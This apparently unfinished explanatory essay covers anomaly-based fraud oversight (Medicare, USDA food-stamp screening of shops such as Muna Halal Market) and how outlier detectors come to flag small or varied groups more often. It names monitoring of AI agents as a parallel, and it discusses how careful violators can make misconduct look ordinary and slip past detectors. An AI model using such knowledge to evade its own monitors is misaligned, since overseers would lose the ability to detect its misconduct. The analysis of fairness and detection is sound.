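# Anomaly-based oversight and stereotypes of normal behaviour, from fraud detection to AI agents

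## What anomaly-based oversight is and how it measures "normal"

Anomaly-based oversight means looking for wrongdoing by describing normal behaviour and investigating whatever departs from that description. Banks use it against card fraud, public agencies against false claims for benefits or health care, and network administrators against intruders. Companies that run AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and software to carry out tasks over many steps, now monitor them in partly similar ways.

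Behaviour can be unusual for innocent reasons. In 2009 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) permanently barred Skyson, a small grocery in Honolulu, from accepting food stamps, the federal benefit that poor households spend on food, because it suspected the shop of trading benefits for cash. Part of its evidence was that 526 card payments at the shop had totals ending in 98 cents. But at least 101 of the 113 items on Skyson's price list had prices ending in 98 cents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Skyson USA, LLC v. United States of America et al* (2010), found that the shop had adequately explained the pattern, and reversed the ban.

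### From records to an investigation

These systems use quite different technology but follow the same five steps. Medicare, the US health programme for elderly and disabled people, is a convenient example because two official documents describe its fraud controls in some detail. *Fraud Prevention System* (2014) is a report to Congress by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026) is by GAO, the federal audit office.

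1. Collect behaviour. Medicare pays more than a billion claims a year, and its Fraud Prevention System screens incoming claims before payment, together with telephone complaints and a list of compromised patient numbers.
2. Build a baseline, which is the description of normal behaviour, learned from data or written as rules, against which the system compares cases. For a clinic this may be the billing of other clinics in the same specialty or area, or the clinic's own past billing.
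3. Score each case. An anomaly score is a number saying how far the case lies from the baseline. Medicare's system also pools the alerts from its various models, so that a provider who looks odd in several ways rises up the list.
4. Apply a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. Medicare's contractors take up the leads in the highest risk tier.
5. Investigate. The contractors visit premises, interview patients and read medical records, and what they find goes back into the system to refine the models.

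People make choices at every step, including steps that look purely technical, such as setting the threshold for flagging a case. P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, note that the number of cases to flag may depend on how much staff time an agency has budgeted for examining them. Someone just above the threshold may therefore be flagged because the agency hired another investigator.

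The choice of what to collect matters just as much. The food-stamp payment system recorded the card, the shop, the time and the amount of each sale at Skyson, but not what the customer bought, so the data could not include the innocent explanation. That explanation could be considered only at the last step, and agencies differ in how much they require at that step. According to GAO, Medicare officials have no authority to deny an individual claim on data analytics alone, although they can suspend payments to a provider while they investigate. In food-stamp cases, the transaction data can be the main ground for a permanent ban.

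### Three ways to build a baseline

An unsupervised outlier detector needs no examples of wrongdoing. It works out what most records look like and gives high scores to those that look different. CMS gives the example of a cardholder who buys more televisions in one day than 99% of cardholders do. The Medicare equivalent is a provider who bills for more services in a day than 99% of similar providers. A semi-supervised detector learns from records that someone has already certified as normal and flags those that do not fit.

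A risk score comes from a model trained on past cases labelled as violations or non-violations. A provider scores high when its characteristics resemble those of providers investigators have already caught, even if it is not rare. Medicare also uses network analysis, which looks for providers that share an address or telephone number with a known offender, so it too depends on whom investigators have already found.

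Written red-flag rules need no statistical training. An expert decides which facts are suspicious, and the system searches for them. Some rules flag facts that are close to proof of fraud, such as a Medicare provider claiming more than 24 hours of care in a single day. Others rely on assumptions about how people behave. One example in the CMS report is a television bought in Florida on the card of someone who lives in California and has charged no flights to it. That rule would flag a thief, but also a customer who drove to Florida or whose employer paid for the ticket.

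People, including researchers, call all three "anomaly detection". *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a literature review, counts models trained on labelled examples of both normal and abnormal behaviour as "supervised" anomaly detection. But many of the famous cases involve no outlier detector in the strict sense. The food-stamp system is mainly a set of written rules. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's 2016 *Final Agency Decision* on a San Diego grocery describes a monthly scan of all shops' transactions for "pre-defined criteria or patterns". Several European authorities trained welfare-fraud models on their own old case files, and those models produce risk scores.

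The difference matters because bias enters each method at a different place. An outlier detector looks for what is rare, and a minority is rare by definition, so the make-up of the data can be enough to raise the scores of its members. In a risk score, bias enters through the labels. If investigators used to look harder at one group, the records will contain more of that group's violations, and the model will learn the pattern. In a written rule, bias enters through the rule-writer's idea of how an ordinary shop or household runs. More data about a minority may therefore help an outlier detector, but it will do little for a risk score if the new records come from the same skewed investigations, and it will not help with a written rule until somebody rewrites the rule.

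Real systems also mix the three types. Medicare's system was running 74 models side by side by the end of its second year, and its designers could convert a model from one type to another as they learned more. *FAIROD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) points out that staff audit the cases an outlier detector flags, and the results then become training labels for a risk score. A skew that began with group size can therefore end up in the case files and be mistaken for a pattern learned from past cases.

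### From "unusual" to "probably wrong"

All three kinds of baseline encourage people to infer that something is probably wrong with a case because it is rare or unlike the others. This inference is part of the classical definition of an outlier, which P and Abraham take from the statistician Hawkins: an observation that deviates "so much from other observations as to arouse suspicion" that a different process generated it. However, a different process can produce a case without any dishonesty being involved.

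Scientists outside fraud detection routinely keep the two ideas apart. *SNAD* (2026), a paper from a project that searches astronomical surveys for strange objects, reserves "outlier" for anything the algorithm finds statistically unusual and "anomaly" for what astronomers want to study. Many outliers turn out to be artefacts or catalogue errors. In medicine, an anomaly can be good news. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of a long-term survivor of a disease.

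The inference is reasonable when two assumptions hold. *Understanding Modern Intrusion Detection Systems* (2017) lists them for a common method of finding attacks on computer networks. The first is that the great majority of traffic is normal, and the second is that malicious traffic is statistically different from it. The first is needed because the system has no labels and its baseline comes from the bulk of the data, so if most activity were malicious, malicious activity would count as normal. The second is needed because the system detects malicious activity only by how it differs from the baseline.

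Both can hold and the inference can still be poor. Let *p* be the share of cases that are violations, *v* the share of violations that look unusual, and *i* the share of innocent cases that look unusual. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unusual case is a violation is

*vp* / (*vp* + *i*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that 1% of cases are violations and 80% of those look unusual. If 1% of innocent cases also look unusual, an unusual case is a violation about 45% of the time, which makes it an excellent lead. If 5% of innocent cases look unusual, the figure drops to 14%, and at 20% it is below 4%. The three examples differ only in how varied honest people are. The share of innocent cases that look unusual, *i*, may be tiny in the population as a whole but large in one part of it.

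The inference worked well in a recent Medicare case. In 2023 and 2024, a group of 15 suppliers allegedly billed the programme for more than $4 billion worth of urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. The claims came suddenly and in extreme volumes. Very few honest suppliers bill like that, so *i* was close to zero. According to GAO, the agency said that early payment suspensions stopped over 99% of the money. It probably helped that a billing spike is a change from a supplier's own past, so a supplier that has always been unlike its peers does not produce one by staying that way.

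Medicare's contractors also try to keep *i* down when they design the models. Medical coders and health professionals advise them on which departures have harmless causes, such as a seasonal illness that raises billing for certain treatments every year. This works only for causes the advisers know about, and knowing the cause is not always enough. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii noted that Skyson had told the USDA about its 98-cent prices. The department's review officer accepted that these prices accounted for more than a third of the suspicious totals, but she still called the pattern strong evidence of fraud because she thought customers would probably have bought other items too and so reached other totals.

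The inference can also fail in the other direction, when misconduct looks ordinary. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* points out that cases that differ in meaning from normal ones can be very close to them in the raw data. A careful fraudster will try to create that similarity. The two failures are connected because investigators' time is limited. Shekhar and colleagues observe that over-policing a minority implies under-policing the majority.

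### The rates, and three meanings of "fair"

The counts below are invented. Two groups live under the same system, and group B is a tenth the size of group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Violators (of whom flagged) | 200 (140) | 20 (14) |
| Innocent people (of whom flagged) | 9,800 (98) | 980 (98) |
| **Base rate**: violators ÷ people | 2% | 2% |
| **Flag rate**: all flagged ÷ people | 2.4% | 11.2% |
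| **False positive rate**: innocent flagged ÷ innocent people | 1% | 10% |
| **Precision**: violators flagged ÷ all flagged | 59% | 12.5% |
| **Proxy**: share living in one particular postcode | 5% | 80% |

Members of groups A and B break the rules at the same rate, and the system catches 70% of violators in each group. But it flags members of group B almost five times as often, and all the additional people it flags are innocent.

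A proxy is a recorded feature that stands in for membership of a group. About 9% of people belong to group B, but 62% of people in the postcode in the last row do. A system that has never seen anyone's group can therefore infer much about group membership from addresses. Deleting the sensitive column does not remove this information, and P and Abraham say that income and occupation may carry it too.

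Three criteria of fairness can be read off the table, and the system fails all of them.

- Statistical parity requires equal flag rates. Here they are 2.4% and 11.2%.
- Equal false positive rates require that an innocent person run the same risk of a flag in either group. Here the risk is ten times higher in group B. This is one half of a stricter criterion, equalised odds, which *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) sets out formally. The other half requires the system to catch violators at the same rate in each group, and that half the invented system does satisfy.
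- Equal precision requires that a flag be equally likely to prove right in either group. In group A, 59 flags in a hundred do. In group B it is one in eight.

Statistical parity is the easiest of these to check because it does not require knowing who is guilty. For the same reason, it guarantees little on its own. Shekhar and colleagues note that picking people entirely at random would satisfy it. An agency can calculate precision once investigators have gone through the flagged cases. The false positive rate is much harder to obtain because it depends on how many of the people nobody investigated are innocent. An agency that examines only flagged cases cannot measure this number directly, but it could estimate it by also checking a random sample of people.

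The criteria also conflict when base rates differ. Suppose a system catches the same share of violators in both groups and has the same false positive rate in both. If it does better than chance, it will flag a larger share of the group with the higher violation rate, which violates statistical parity.

### What counts as a stereotype

In oversight, stereotyping means treating a group's typical traits as evidence against its individual members, even if the belief about the group is true.

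In the Skyson case, the USDA's review officer used a general picture of homeless people to decide what particular customers must have been doing. The officer doubted that homeless customers had bought food in large amounts, because homeless people probably lacked transport and had nowhere to store or cook the food. That may well be true of many, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii had evidence that homeless people sometimes band together and take turns buying for the group, that some shelters provide storage, and that canned goods need little preparation. It concluded that large purchases by homeless people were reasonable.

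The same thing can happen even when nobody has such a picture in mind. In the table, the system raises 350 flags, of which 154, or 44%, are correct. An investigator who knows that figure will reasonably assume that each flag has a nearly even chance of being correct, but for a flagged member of group B the chance is one in eight. The system gives the flagged trait the same weight for everyone, even though the trait is ten times as common among innocent members of group B as among innocent members of group A, and is therefore much weaker evidence against a member of group B.

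This can happen without any designer intending it or even knowing that the group exists. P and Abraham argue that a model of mainstream behaviour risks, by design, following the habits of the majority. The San Diego grocery, Muna Halal Market, had Somali owners and a largely Somali clientele. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service stated that the recipient records contain no information on race or ethnicity, but the scan still picked out the shop's many sales ending in zero cents, among other patterns. The owners' lawyer explained that the shop sold meat by the package and whole goats at round prices, and the reviewer accepted that such totals could be legitimate. The case shows that a pricing habit counted as a sign of fraud until someone explained it, but it does not show that an innocent shop lost its licence, because the reviewer upheld the ban based on three other patterns.

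A higher flag rate for one group does not by itself show that a system is stereotyping. In the table, group B's excess is clearly an error because both groups have the same base rate, but real agencies seldom know their base rates that well. Counting a trait against someone is not always stereotyping either, even when the trait is more common in one group. For example, billing for more than 24 hours of care in a day is damning evidence against any provider, even if most such bills come from one town.

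## Why detectors give small and varied groups higher anomaly scores

An unsupervised outlier detector builds its baseline from everyone in the data, so the largest group has the most influence on what counts as normal. A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be and that group size alone cannot produce it.

### A worked example

Suppose a system records how much each of 1,000 people spends on an average visit to a shop. The 950 members of Group A average 10 dollars, and the 50 members of Group B average 14. Within each group, the amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 dollar, so about two-thirds of members are within a dollar of their group's average. Nobody has done anything wrong, so every flag is a false positive.

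1. Find the centre. The average over all 1,000 people is (950 × 10 + 50 × 14) / 1,000 = 10.2.
2. Find the spread. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has a part from inside the groups (1) and a part from the gap between them (0.95 × 0.05 × 4² = 0.76). The total is 1.76, and its square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.33.
3. Set the threshold. If the system flags anyone more than 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, it flags people who spend less than 6.88 or more than 13.52.
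4. Count the flags. The average member of group B spends 14, which is already over the upper limit. Only the 31% of the group who spend less than 13.52 escape, so the system flags about 69%. A member of group A has to spend 3.52 more or 3.12 less than the group's average to get a flag, and about 0.1% do.

That makes about 34 flags in group B and one in group A, so group B, with 5% of the population, has 97% of the flags.

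The table gives the result of the same calculation under other conditions.

| Condition | Flag rate, group A | Flag rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline, 950 and 50 people | 0.1% | 69% |
| One baseline, 500 and 500 people | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| A separate baseline for each group | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| One baseline, 950 and 50, but group B averages 11 | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| One baseline, 950 and 50, both groups average 10 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
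| As above, but group B's standard deviation is 2 | 0.7% | 18% |
| As above, with 500 and 500 people | under 0.01% | 4.8% |

When the groups are equally large, the centre moves to 12 and the standard deviation grows to 2.24. The disparity disappears, but mainly because the detector now misses almost everything. A member of group A could spend 17 dollars, seven standard deviations above the group's average, without being flagged. Someone who spends exactly 12 dollars, which is unusual in either group, gets the lowest anomaly score.

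Separate baselines remove the disparity without this loss. They raise the number of flags in group A from one to about twelve and cut the number in group B from 34 to fewer than one. However, they require data on who belongs to which group.

The last three rows are the ones I would most expect a reader to overlook, so they deserve a word each.

When both groups have the same average and the same spread, the system flags them at the same rate, however small group B is. A group's size matters only if the group differs from the others in something the system records. A difference in spread is enough. If group B has the same average but twice the standard deviation, the system flags 18% of it. Making the groups equally large does not remove the disparity, because the more varied group still supplies nearly all the extreme values.

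The disparity also depends on how small the group is. With averages of 10 and 14, the system flags 90% of group B when the group is 1% of the population, 38% when it is 10%, and about 6.5% when it is 20%.

### How four detectors score a case

Real systems record many features, which makes distance from a simple average a poor measure of how anomalous a case is. Four common detectors use more elaborate methods instead.

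Local outlier factor compares how crowded a case's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. P and Abraham set out the steps.

1. Find the *k* cases nearest to the case in question, where *k* is a number that the analyst chooses. Do the same for each of those neighbours, and note how far away its own *k*-th neighbour is.
2. Average the distances from the case to its neighbours. Where a distance is shorter than the one noted for that neighbour, use the longer figure, which makes the result more stable. The inverse of the average is the local density.
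3. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of the case. A score near 1 means that the case is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means that the neighbours live in a much denser region.

In the worked example, members of group B are more thinly spread than members of group A, but with *k* set to 20, most of them would score close to 1 because their neighbours are also thinly spread. If *k* is set to 100, each member's score rises because there are only 49 other members of group B, so at least 51 of its neighbours must come from the denser group A. The analyst's choice of *k* can decide whether a small group looks anomalous.

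P and Abraham describe two opposite errors. In the first, 75% of the people in a dataset are men, and the distance measure treats people of the same sex as more alike. An unusual woman will then have fewer close neighbours than an equally unusual man, so she will get a higher anomaly score. In the second, the designers have adjusted the measure so that men and women mix evenly, but have not considered a much smaller gender minority. Its members may form a tight, separate cluster, which local outlier factor will not flag.

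Isolation forest measures how many random splits it takes to separate a case from the rest of the data. Each split divides the data at a random value of a randomly chosen feature, and the method averages the number of splits over many repetitions. A case in a crowded region takes many splits to separate, and a case that takes few gets a high anomaly score. The method does not adjust for how crowded a case's neighbours are, so members of a thinly spread group can score high even when they are entirely typical of that group.

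An autoencoder is a neural network in two parts. The encoder *E* compresses a record *x* into a few numbers, and the decoder *D* rebuilds the record from them. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, meaning the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt record:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *D*(*E*(*x*))‖².

Training adjusts the network to minimize the average error over all records. If a group supplies 5% of the records, large errors on them barely affect that average, so the network may reproduce the majority's patterns well and the group's badly.

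One-class SVDD (support vector data description), in its modern form, uses a neural network *φ* that turns each record into a point. Training brings all the points as close as possible to a fixed centre *c*, and the anomaly score is the squared distance that remains:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*φ*(*x*) − *c*‖².

This method is the closest to the worked example, except that the network first transforms the data. It has a single centre, so it can represent only one pattern of normal data, whereas an autoencoder can learn several.

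*SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) extends the point about proxies to such detectors: if group membership strongly affects which records resemble each other, the results of any method that relies on distance, density or partitions will reflect that pattern. A group's size in the data can also differ from its real size. *When Identical Rows Disagree* (2026) gives the example of a record that occurs 500 times, which may represent 500 legitimate transactions or one transaction that a database operation copied. In either case, ordinary detectors based on density, neighbours or isolation let the number of copies affect the scores. A record-keeping fault could therefore make one group's habits look more common than they are.

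### What happens when a group shrinks

Shekhar and colleagues simulated two equally sized groups with two features each, then gradually made one group smaller relative to the other. The smaller group's anomaly scores rose, and so did its flag rate compared with the majority's.

They also ran a plain autoencoder on six datasets, two of them synthetic. In each, the majority was four or five times as large as the minority, and about 5% of each group were true outliers, such as abusive tweets or customers who had fallen behind on payments. A detector that picked out only the true outliers would therefore have flagged both groups at about the same rate.

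| Dataset | Minority group | Flag rate, majority | Flag rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | Simulated | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| Synthetic 2 | Simulated | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| Tweets | African-American dialect | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Credit-card customers | Aged 25 or under | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Census incomes | Women, whose number the researchers had reduced | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Internet advertisements | Assigned at random | 2.9% | 3.2% |

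The minority has the higher rate in all six rows, but the advertisements serve as a control. That dataset had no demographic information, so the researchers assigned each item to a group at random. This minority was as small as the others but did not differ systematically from the majority, and its higher rate amounts to about one extra flagged item. This fits the worked example, in which a small group without a distinctive feature has no disparity.

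The tweets are the most worrying case. The detector flagged tweets in African-American dialect almost three times as often as the rest, although abuse was equally common in both groups. It was also hardly better than chance at ranking abusive tweets above harmless ones. The unusual language evidently affected the scores far more than the abuse did. The group labels contain errors, though, because another model guessed each tweet's dialect.

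These results come from one type of detector, but Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, compared four: local outlier factor, isolation forest, an autoencoder, and FairOD, the version of the autoencoder that Shekhar and colleagues modified to even out flag rates. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same base rate, either 5% or 10%. Each person had five features related to wrongdoing, five proxies that revealed only group membership, and five irrelevant features. They then damaged one group's data in four ways, one at a time.

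- They deleted members at random, up to 80% of the group.
- They deleted only violators, so that the group's recorded base rate fell.
- They distorted the group's measurements, mainly by making them noisier.
- They changed some members' proxies to resemble the other group's, as people might do if they feared discrimination.

In every run, each detector flagged as many people as there were true violators, so for every violator it missed, it flagged an innocent person.

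Shrinking the group made isolation forest flag it much more often, with a higher false positive rate and lower precision. The remaining members were further apart, so fewer cuts were needed to separate them. The autoencoder erred in the same direction but less severely, and FairOD stayed close to equal rates.

Local outlier factor did the opposite, flagging the shrunken group less and wrongly flagging more members of the full-sized one. The violators in this test behaved alike and formed their own cluster. As the honest members of the shrunken group thinned out, the violators' distance from them became less unusual relative to the spacing of nearby points. The detector therefore missed more violators in that group and flagged more honest members of the full-sized group instead.

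Local outlier factor can also be the worse choice for minorities. Altering the proxies roughly reversed the results for local outlier factor and isolation forest. The affected group broke up into many small clusters, and local outlier factor flagged these so heavily that beyond a certain point it flagged nobody in the other group. Isolation forest did much better, because a cut on a feature related to wrongdoing can separate a violator whatever the proxies look like. Even FairOD had a higher false positive rate in the fragmented group, although its overall flag rates were better balanced.

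The other two kinds of damage affected the four detectors more uniformly. Deleting violators lowered precision in the affected group for all four, because they kept flagging that group at a rate above its reduced base rate. Noisy measurements did little harm when violators clustered together, but when violators were scattered, honest people with noisy records became hard to tell apart from them, and all four detectors treated the noisier group worse.

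### Accurate data can produce the same disparity

Ding and colleagues argue that collecting better data will often fail to prevent such results, because the properties they created by damaging the data also occur naturally. Groups can differ in how densely their members cluster, how much they vary, how many subgroups they contain and how often they break the rules.

"Asian" and "Hispanic" are broad labels for populations that contain many distinct communities, so a detector may find several small clusters in what a form records as one group. In 2011 Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block accounts with uncommon names because they assumed the names were fake. African first names are very diverse, so such a rule could easily catch people who had given their real names.

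The paper supports the argument with proofs for two of the detectors. When two groups have equal sizes and base rates but one is more thinly spread, isolation forest is more likely to make its cuts among the sparser group's members, which raises that group's flag rate. Local outlier factor instead tends to give higher scores to violators in the denser group. If one group consists of several subgroups, local outlier factor can both flag that group's honest members and miss its violators. The researchers also reran their simulations with base rates that differed from the start, and the results resembled those from deleting violators.

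All the people in this evidence are simulated, the distributions are simple, and real data may have several of these problems at once. The researchers also tuned each detector to perform as well as possible on each dataset, which an agency could not do without already knowing the right answers. The results are therefore better evidence of how disparities can arise than of how large they are in any actual fraud unit. But a simulation is adequate evidence that the mechanism does not require faulty data.

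Xiao, Tang and Fan (2025), in *Fairness-aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection*, consider detectors that learn only from normal records. They prove that without further assumptions such a detector cannot guarantee either statistical parity or an equal chance of catching violators in each group, unless it flags everyone or no one. Both criteria depend on how the detector will score violations, and its training data contains none. It can aim for an equal false positive rate across groups, since that depends only on normal cases. Any further guarantee requires assuming that fairness among normal cases carries over to violations. Xiao and colleagues think this is often reasonable, because violations tend to be distorted versions of normal behaviour. The assumption seems less plausible for fraud, where people may deliberately choose behaviour that hides them, than for the worn bearings and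 blocked valves that the paper gives as examples.

### Do minorities always fare worse?

If anomaly detection always harmed minorities, a broad survey of groups should find disparities nearly everywhere. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) reports something close to such a survey, using 50,000 face photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and about 13,000 from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The two collections have 111 tags in total, for traits such as sex, race, beards and hats. The paper tests an autoencoder and a one-class SVDD on both collections, which gives 222 results.

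The ratio for each tag was the flag rate of people who had it divided by the flag rate of people who did not, or the inverse if that was larger. A ratio of 1 means both groups were flagged at the same rate. Over 70% of the ratios were below 1.2, and fewer than 2% of groups fared badly under every combination of detector and collection.

The disparities that did occur depended on the combination of trait, detector and dataset. On CelebA, the autoencoder flagged people with beards more than three times as often as others, while the SVDD's ratio for beards was only 1.27. For grey hair, the SVDD produced a large disparity, with a ratio of 2.45, compared with 1.05 for the autoencoder. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the ratios for both traits were below 1.2 with both detectors.

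Livanos and Davidson found more disparity where the definition of normal was narrower. The average ratio was 1.4 on CelebA, whose subjects come overwhelmingly from film, television and music, and 1.13 on the other collection, which also includes politicians, athletes and criminals. The SVDD, with its single centre, was less fair than the autoencoder. A narrower definition of normal is a plausible explanation for both differences and agrees with the worked example, but the evidence comes from two collections and two detectors, which also differ in other ways.

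Group size was the weakest of the four explanations tested. Rosy cheeks appear in about 6% of CelebA images, yet the autoencoder's ratio for them was only 1.04, while high cheekbones appear in roughly half and had a ratio of 1.55. The strongest explanation was that a group's images were harder for the detector to compress. This is nearly true by definition for the autoencoder, because its anomaly score is the compression error. It shows where the disparity arises, but not why those images were hard to compress.

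The 70% figure offers only limited reassurance. Many of the tags, such as a slightly open mouth, do not describe groups that anybody worries about. A ratio of 1.5 also does not show whether the detector flags the smaller group more often or less often than the larger one. The results for race were mixed. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, where about 4% of the images carry the tag "Black", the ratio for that tag was 1.12 with the autoencoder and 1.35 with the SVDD.

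But anomaly detection does not always harm minorities. Local outlier factor flagged a shrunken group less, the randomly assigned minority of advertisements had almost no disparity, and some rare facial traits made little difference. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) studied a different method, screening census records by the number of matching attributes. It found that Asian-Pacific Islander men were the most exposed group and Black women the least, and that the gap between them widened as the threshold rose.

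A minority is at risk of higher anomaly scores when the detector's standard of normal comes largely from the majority's data and the minority's members either differ from the majority in the recorded features or vary more among themselves. These conditions are common. Shekhar and colleagues used groups that really differed in five datasets, and the minority had the higher flag rate in all five. In the simulations by Ding and colleagues, most of the disparities disadvantaged the group whose data they had altered.

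Results for one trait at a time can also miss disparities that affect people with several traits. *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs* (Davidson and Ravi, 2025) also used CelebA, but examined combinations of traits. It counted a group as unfairly treated if the group's balance between flagged and unflagged people was more than 20% away from the ideal. An ordinary SVDD failed this test for 39% of two-trait combinations and 49% of three-trait combinations. A version modified to be fair to each group separately succeeded for those groups, but its failures on combinations were higher, at 48% for two traits and 64% for three.

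## When rules define normal behaviour: food-stamp shops and Danish households

The US Department of Agriculture uses written rules to screen shops that accept food stamps, but it applies them to habits that the rule-writers did not have in mind. Denmark's screening of households on benefits has the same problem, although officials' assumptions about normal life affect that screening partly through models that learn from data.

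### How ALERT flags a shop

The department's screening system, ALERT, screens mainly for trafficking, which means trading benefits for cash. In a typical case, the shop charges a customer's benefit card for food the customer doesn't take home, gives the customer part of the sum in cash and keeps the rest. Four of the patterns ALERT flags matter most here, and each is plausibly connected with trafficking.

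- Many totals end in the same number of cents. People who invent a sale may well choose a round sum.
- Purchases follow one another very quickly. Charging a card takes seconds, but ringing up and packing a large order takes minutes.
- The same card pays several times within a short period, perhaps because the shop has split one large trade into smaller ones.
- Single purchases are very large.

The system compares a shop with the average for its type, or with other shops that the user selects. A halal market registered as a medium grocery store may therefore be compared with an average based mostly on groceries whose customers don't buy whole goats.

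The USDA Food and Nutrition Service justifies the patterns by pointing out that they appeared consistently in the transactions of shops that investigators caught trafficking on site. But studying only guilty shops cannot show how often honest shops have the same patterns. NACS Magazine's *It's Not a SNAP*, from the convenience-store trade press, contends that the department has never tested its method on shops that do not traffic, and that it wrongly charges one shop in seven. The trade has an obvious interest in the matter, and it is hard to see how anyone could know the one-in-seven figure without such a test.

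It is also unclear who chose the cut-offs. Douglas Edward Wilson, a department analyst who had worked with ALERT for more than a decade, testified in 2017 that he had no idea who had originally set its parameters. The Intercept's *How an Algorithm Kicks Small Businesses Out of the Food Stamps Program* reports his testimony and adds that the department disqualified more than 1,600 shops that year, over 90% of them convenience stores or small groceries. These figures alone do not show bias, since small shops may traffic benefits more often and may also make up most of the shops in the programme.

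Once the department has accused a shop, the shop rarely wins. Gilda Torres, who oversaw disqualifications in New England and several states further south, testified that her office sent charge letters to more than 95% of the flagged shops referred to it. Every case that reached her from 2015 to 2017 ended in a permanent ban. A shop has ten days to answer a charge letter, though it can ask for more time. In 2017, only 4% of shops nationwide persuaded the department at that stage. Shops requested 1,283 administrative reviews that year, and the reviewers reversed 20 disqualifications, or 1.6%.

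A reversal rate that low could mean that nearly all the charges were right, or that honest shops cannot meet the standard of proof. It is impossible to tell which from the figures alone, because the shop has to prove its case and the reviewer does not have to establish what happened.

Undercover work in the same year had very different results, with investigators finding trafficking in fewer than 6% of 5,557 checks. I would not read too much into the contrast, because a shopkeeper who trades cash with regular customers may refuse a stranger, and the two methods may not target the same shops. Raul Barrios, who works with small New York groceries for an anti-hunger organisation, thinks that up to half of the shops banned on algorithmic evidence did not commit fraud. His guess is informed, but he mostly hears the shops' side.

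The department told The Intercept that ALERT is only one tool, and that staff, not the system, decide whether to open a case, after looking at complaints, the owner's history and records of store visits. But Torres testified that the "investigative analysis" in such cases relies mainly on ALERT data, and that agency staff do not usually visit the shop. Contractors visit instead, sometimes months before the charge, to photograph the stock and measure the floor.

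### Muna Halal Market, flag by flag

The review of Muna Halal Market, the Somali-owned grocery in San Diego, shows how owners and officials argue about these patterns. The charges covered August to November 2015 and included all four patterns. Under the review's rules, the owners had to show that the ban was more likely wrong than right.

The owners explained the round sums by saying that the shop charged whole-number prices. They submitted receipts from customers who had not used food stamps, and these totals also ended in zero cents. That is good evidence, because those customers had no benefits to trade. The reviewer accepted the explanation, although she doubted the owners' photographs, which were undated and showed goods that the contractor had found in small quantities or not at all.

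The owners' lawyer explained the rapid purchases by saying that customers often telephoned their orders ahead. Staff packed the food and wrote the total on a slip, so the cashier had only one amount to enter. The shop also had two tills. The reviewer answered that the contractor had seen no trolleys or baskets, and that without them large orders would be slow to handle. But a shop that packs orders in advance has less need for baskets, so this observation fits the owners' account about as well as it fits the charge. Her stronger point was that the department had asked for the slips and the lawyer had not sent any.

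**Repeat purchases.** The lawyer counted 86 alleged violations, of which only 16 involved charges two to six minutes apart. He suggested that customers had forgotten something, added items to a telephone order, or bought one thing first to find out how much was left on the card. The reviewer checked these explanations against the same households' purchases elsewhere. One customer had used the card at two other shops that morning, then spent $27.99 at Muna and another $102.99 there ten minutes later. The customer presumably already knew the balance, and the second sum looks too large for a forgotten item. This makes the lawyer's explanations less likely in that case, although the reviewer conceded that purchases under this flag might have been legitimate.

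The lawyer said the large purchases came from families buying whole goats and large bags of rice, and that many waited until their monthly benefits arrived. Most of the flagged purchases fell in the first ten days of the month, and one customer spent $389.19 on 1 August and $379.80 on 1 September. This timing supports his account only weakly, because people who sell their benefits may also do so as soon as the benefits arrive. The reviewer noted that 15 other groceries and supermarkets were within a mile, and that some customers had spent less at halal shops with apparently better stock. She accepted that two of the households were large and might have bought halal meat at Muna. But the shop's till printed "GROCERY" for every item, so the receipts could not show what anyone had bought.

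The strongest evidence against the shop is the reviewer's finding that Muna's supplier invoices did not cover the sums it had taken in food stamps. This evidence does not depend on any view of how people normally shop, because a grocery cannot sell food it has not acquired. The size of the gap is unknown because officials removed the figures from the public version. They had also excluded some invoices, for reasons such as incomplete supplier details.

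The department banned the shop without having to catch anyone trading benefits for cash. The transaction data were the "primary basis" for the ban, and the reviewer treated trafficking as the most likely explanation because the owners had not documented a better one. The case established that the shop could not document its sales, which does not prove trafficking. This one case also cannot show whether shops with Somali customers are flagged more often than others, and that would be hard to find out because the department lacks data on customers' ethnicity.

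### P&L Deli: a flag that found a different offence

Porfirio Mejia, the owner of 128 P&L Deli Grocery in northern Manhattan, let regular customers take food on credit and pay when their benefits arrived. One payment could cover several weeks of groceries and run to hundreds of dollars. ALERT flagged these payments as unusually large, which led to the ban.

More than 30 neighbours wrote letters to support him. The department wanted itemised receipts, but his tills at the time had printed only totals, and he permanently lost the right to accept food stamps. He told The Intercept that he lost 35 to 40% of his income as a result.

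Mejia admits that he broke the rules, which forbid shops to sell on credit to food-stamp customers. Whether the flag was a false positive therefore depends on what ALERT is meant to detect. The flag was correct if the target is any violation, but wrong if the target is trafficking and his account is true. The regulations define trafficking as exchanging benefits for cash or for anything other than eligible food, which does not obviously cover a customer paying late for rice and vegetables. An agency that counts every confirmed violation as a success will report higher precision than one that counts only the offence it set out to find.

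The two shops failed to clear themselves for much the same reason: their tills did not record individual items. Small shops with cheap equipment have this disadvantage whether or not they are honest. Both cases became public because the owners disputed the bans, so the cases cannot show how common such bans are.

### Food-stamp enforcement in 2025 and 2026

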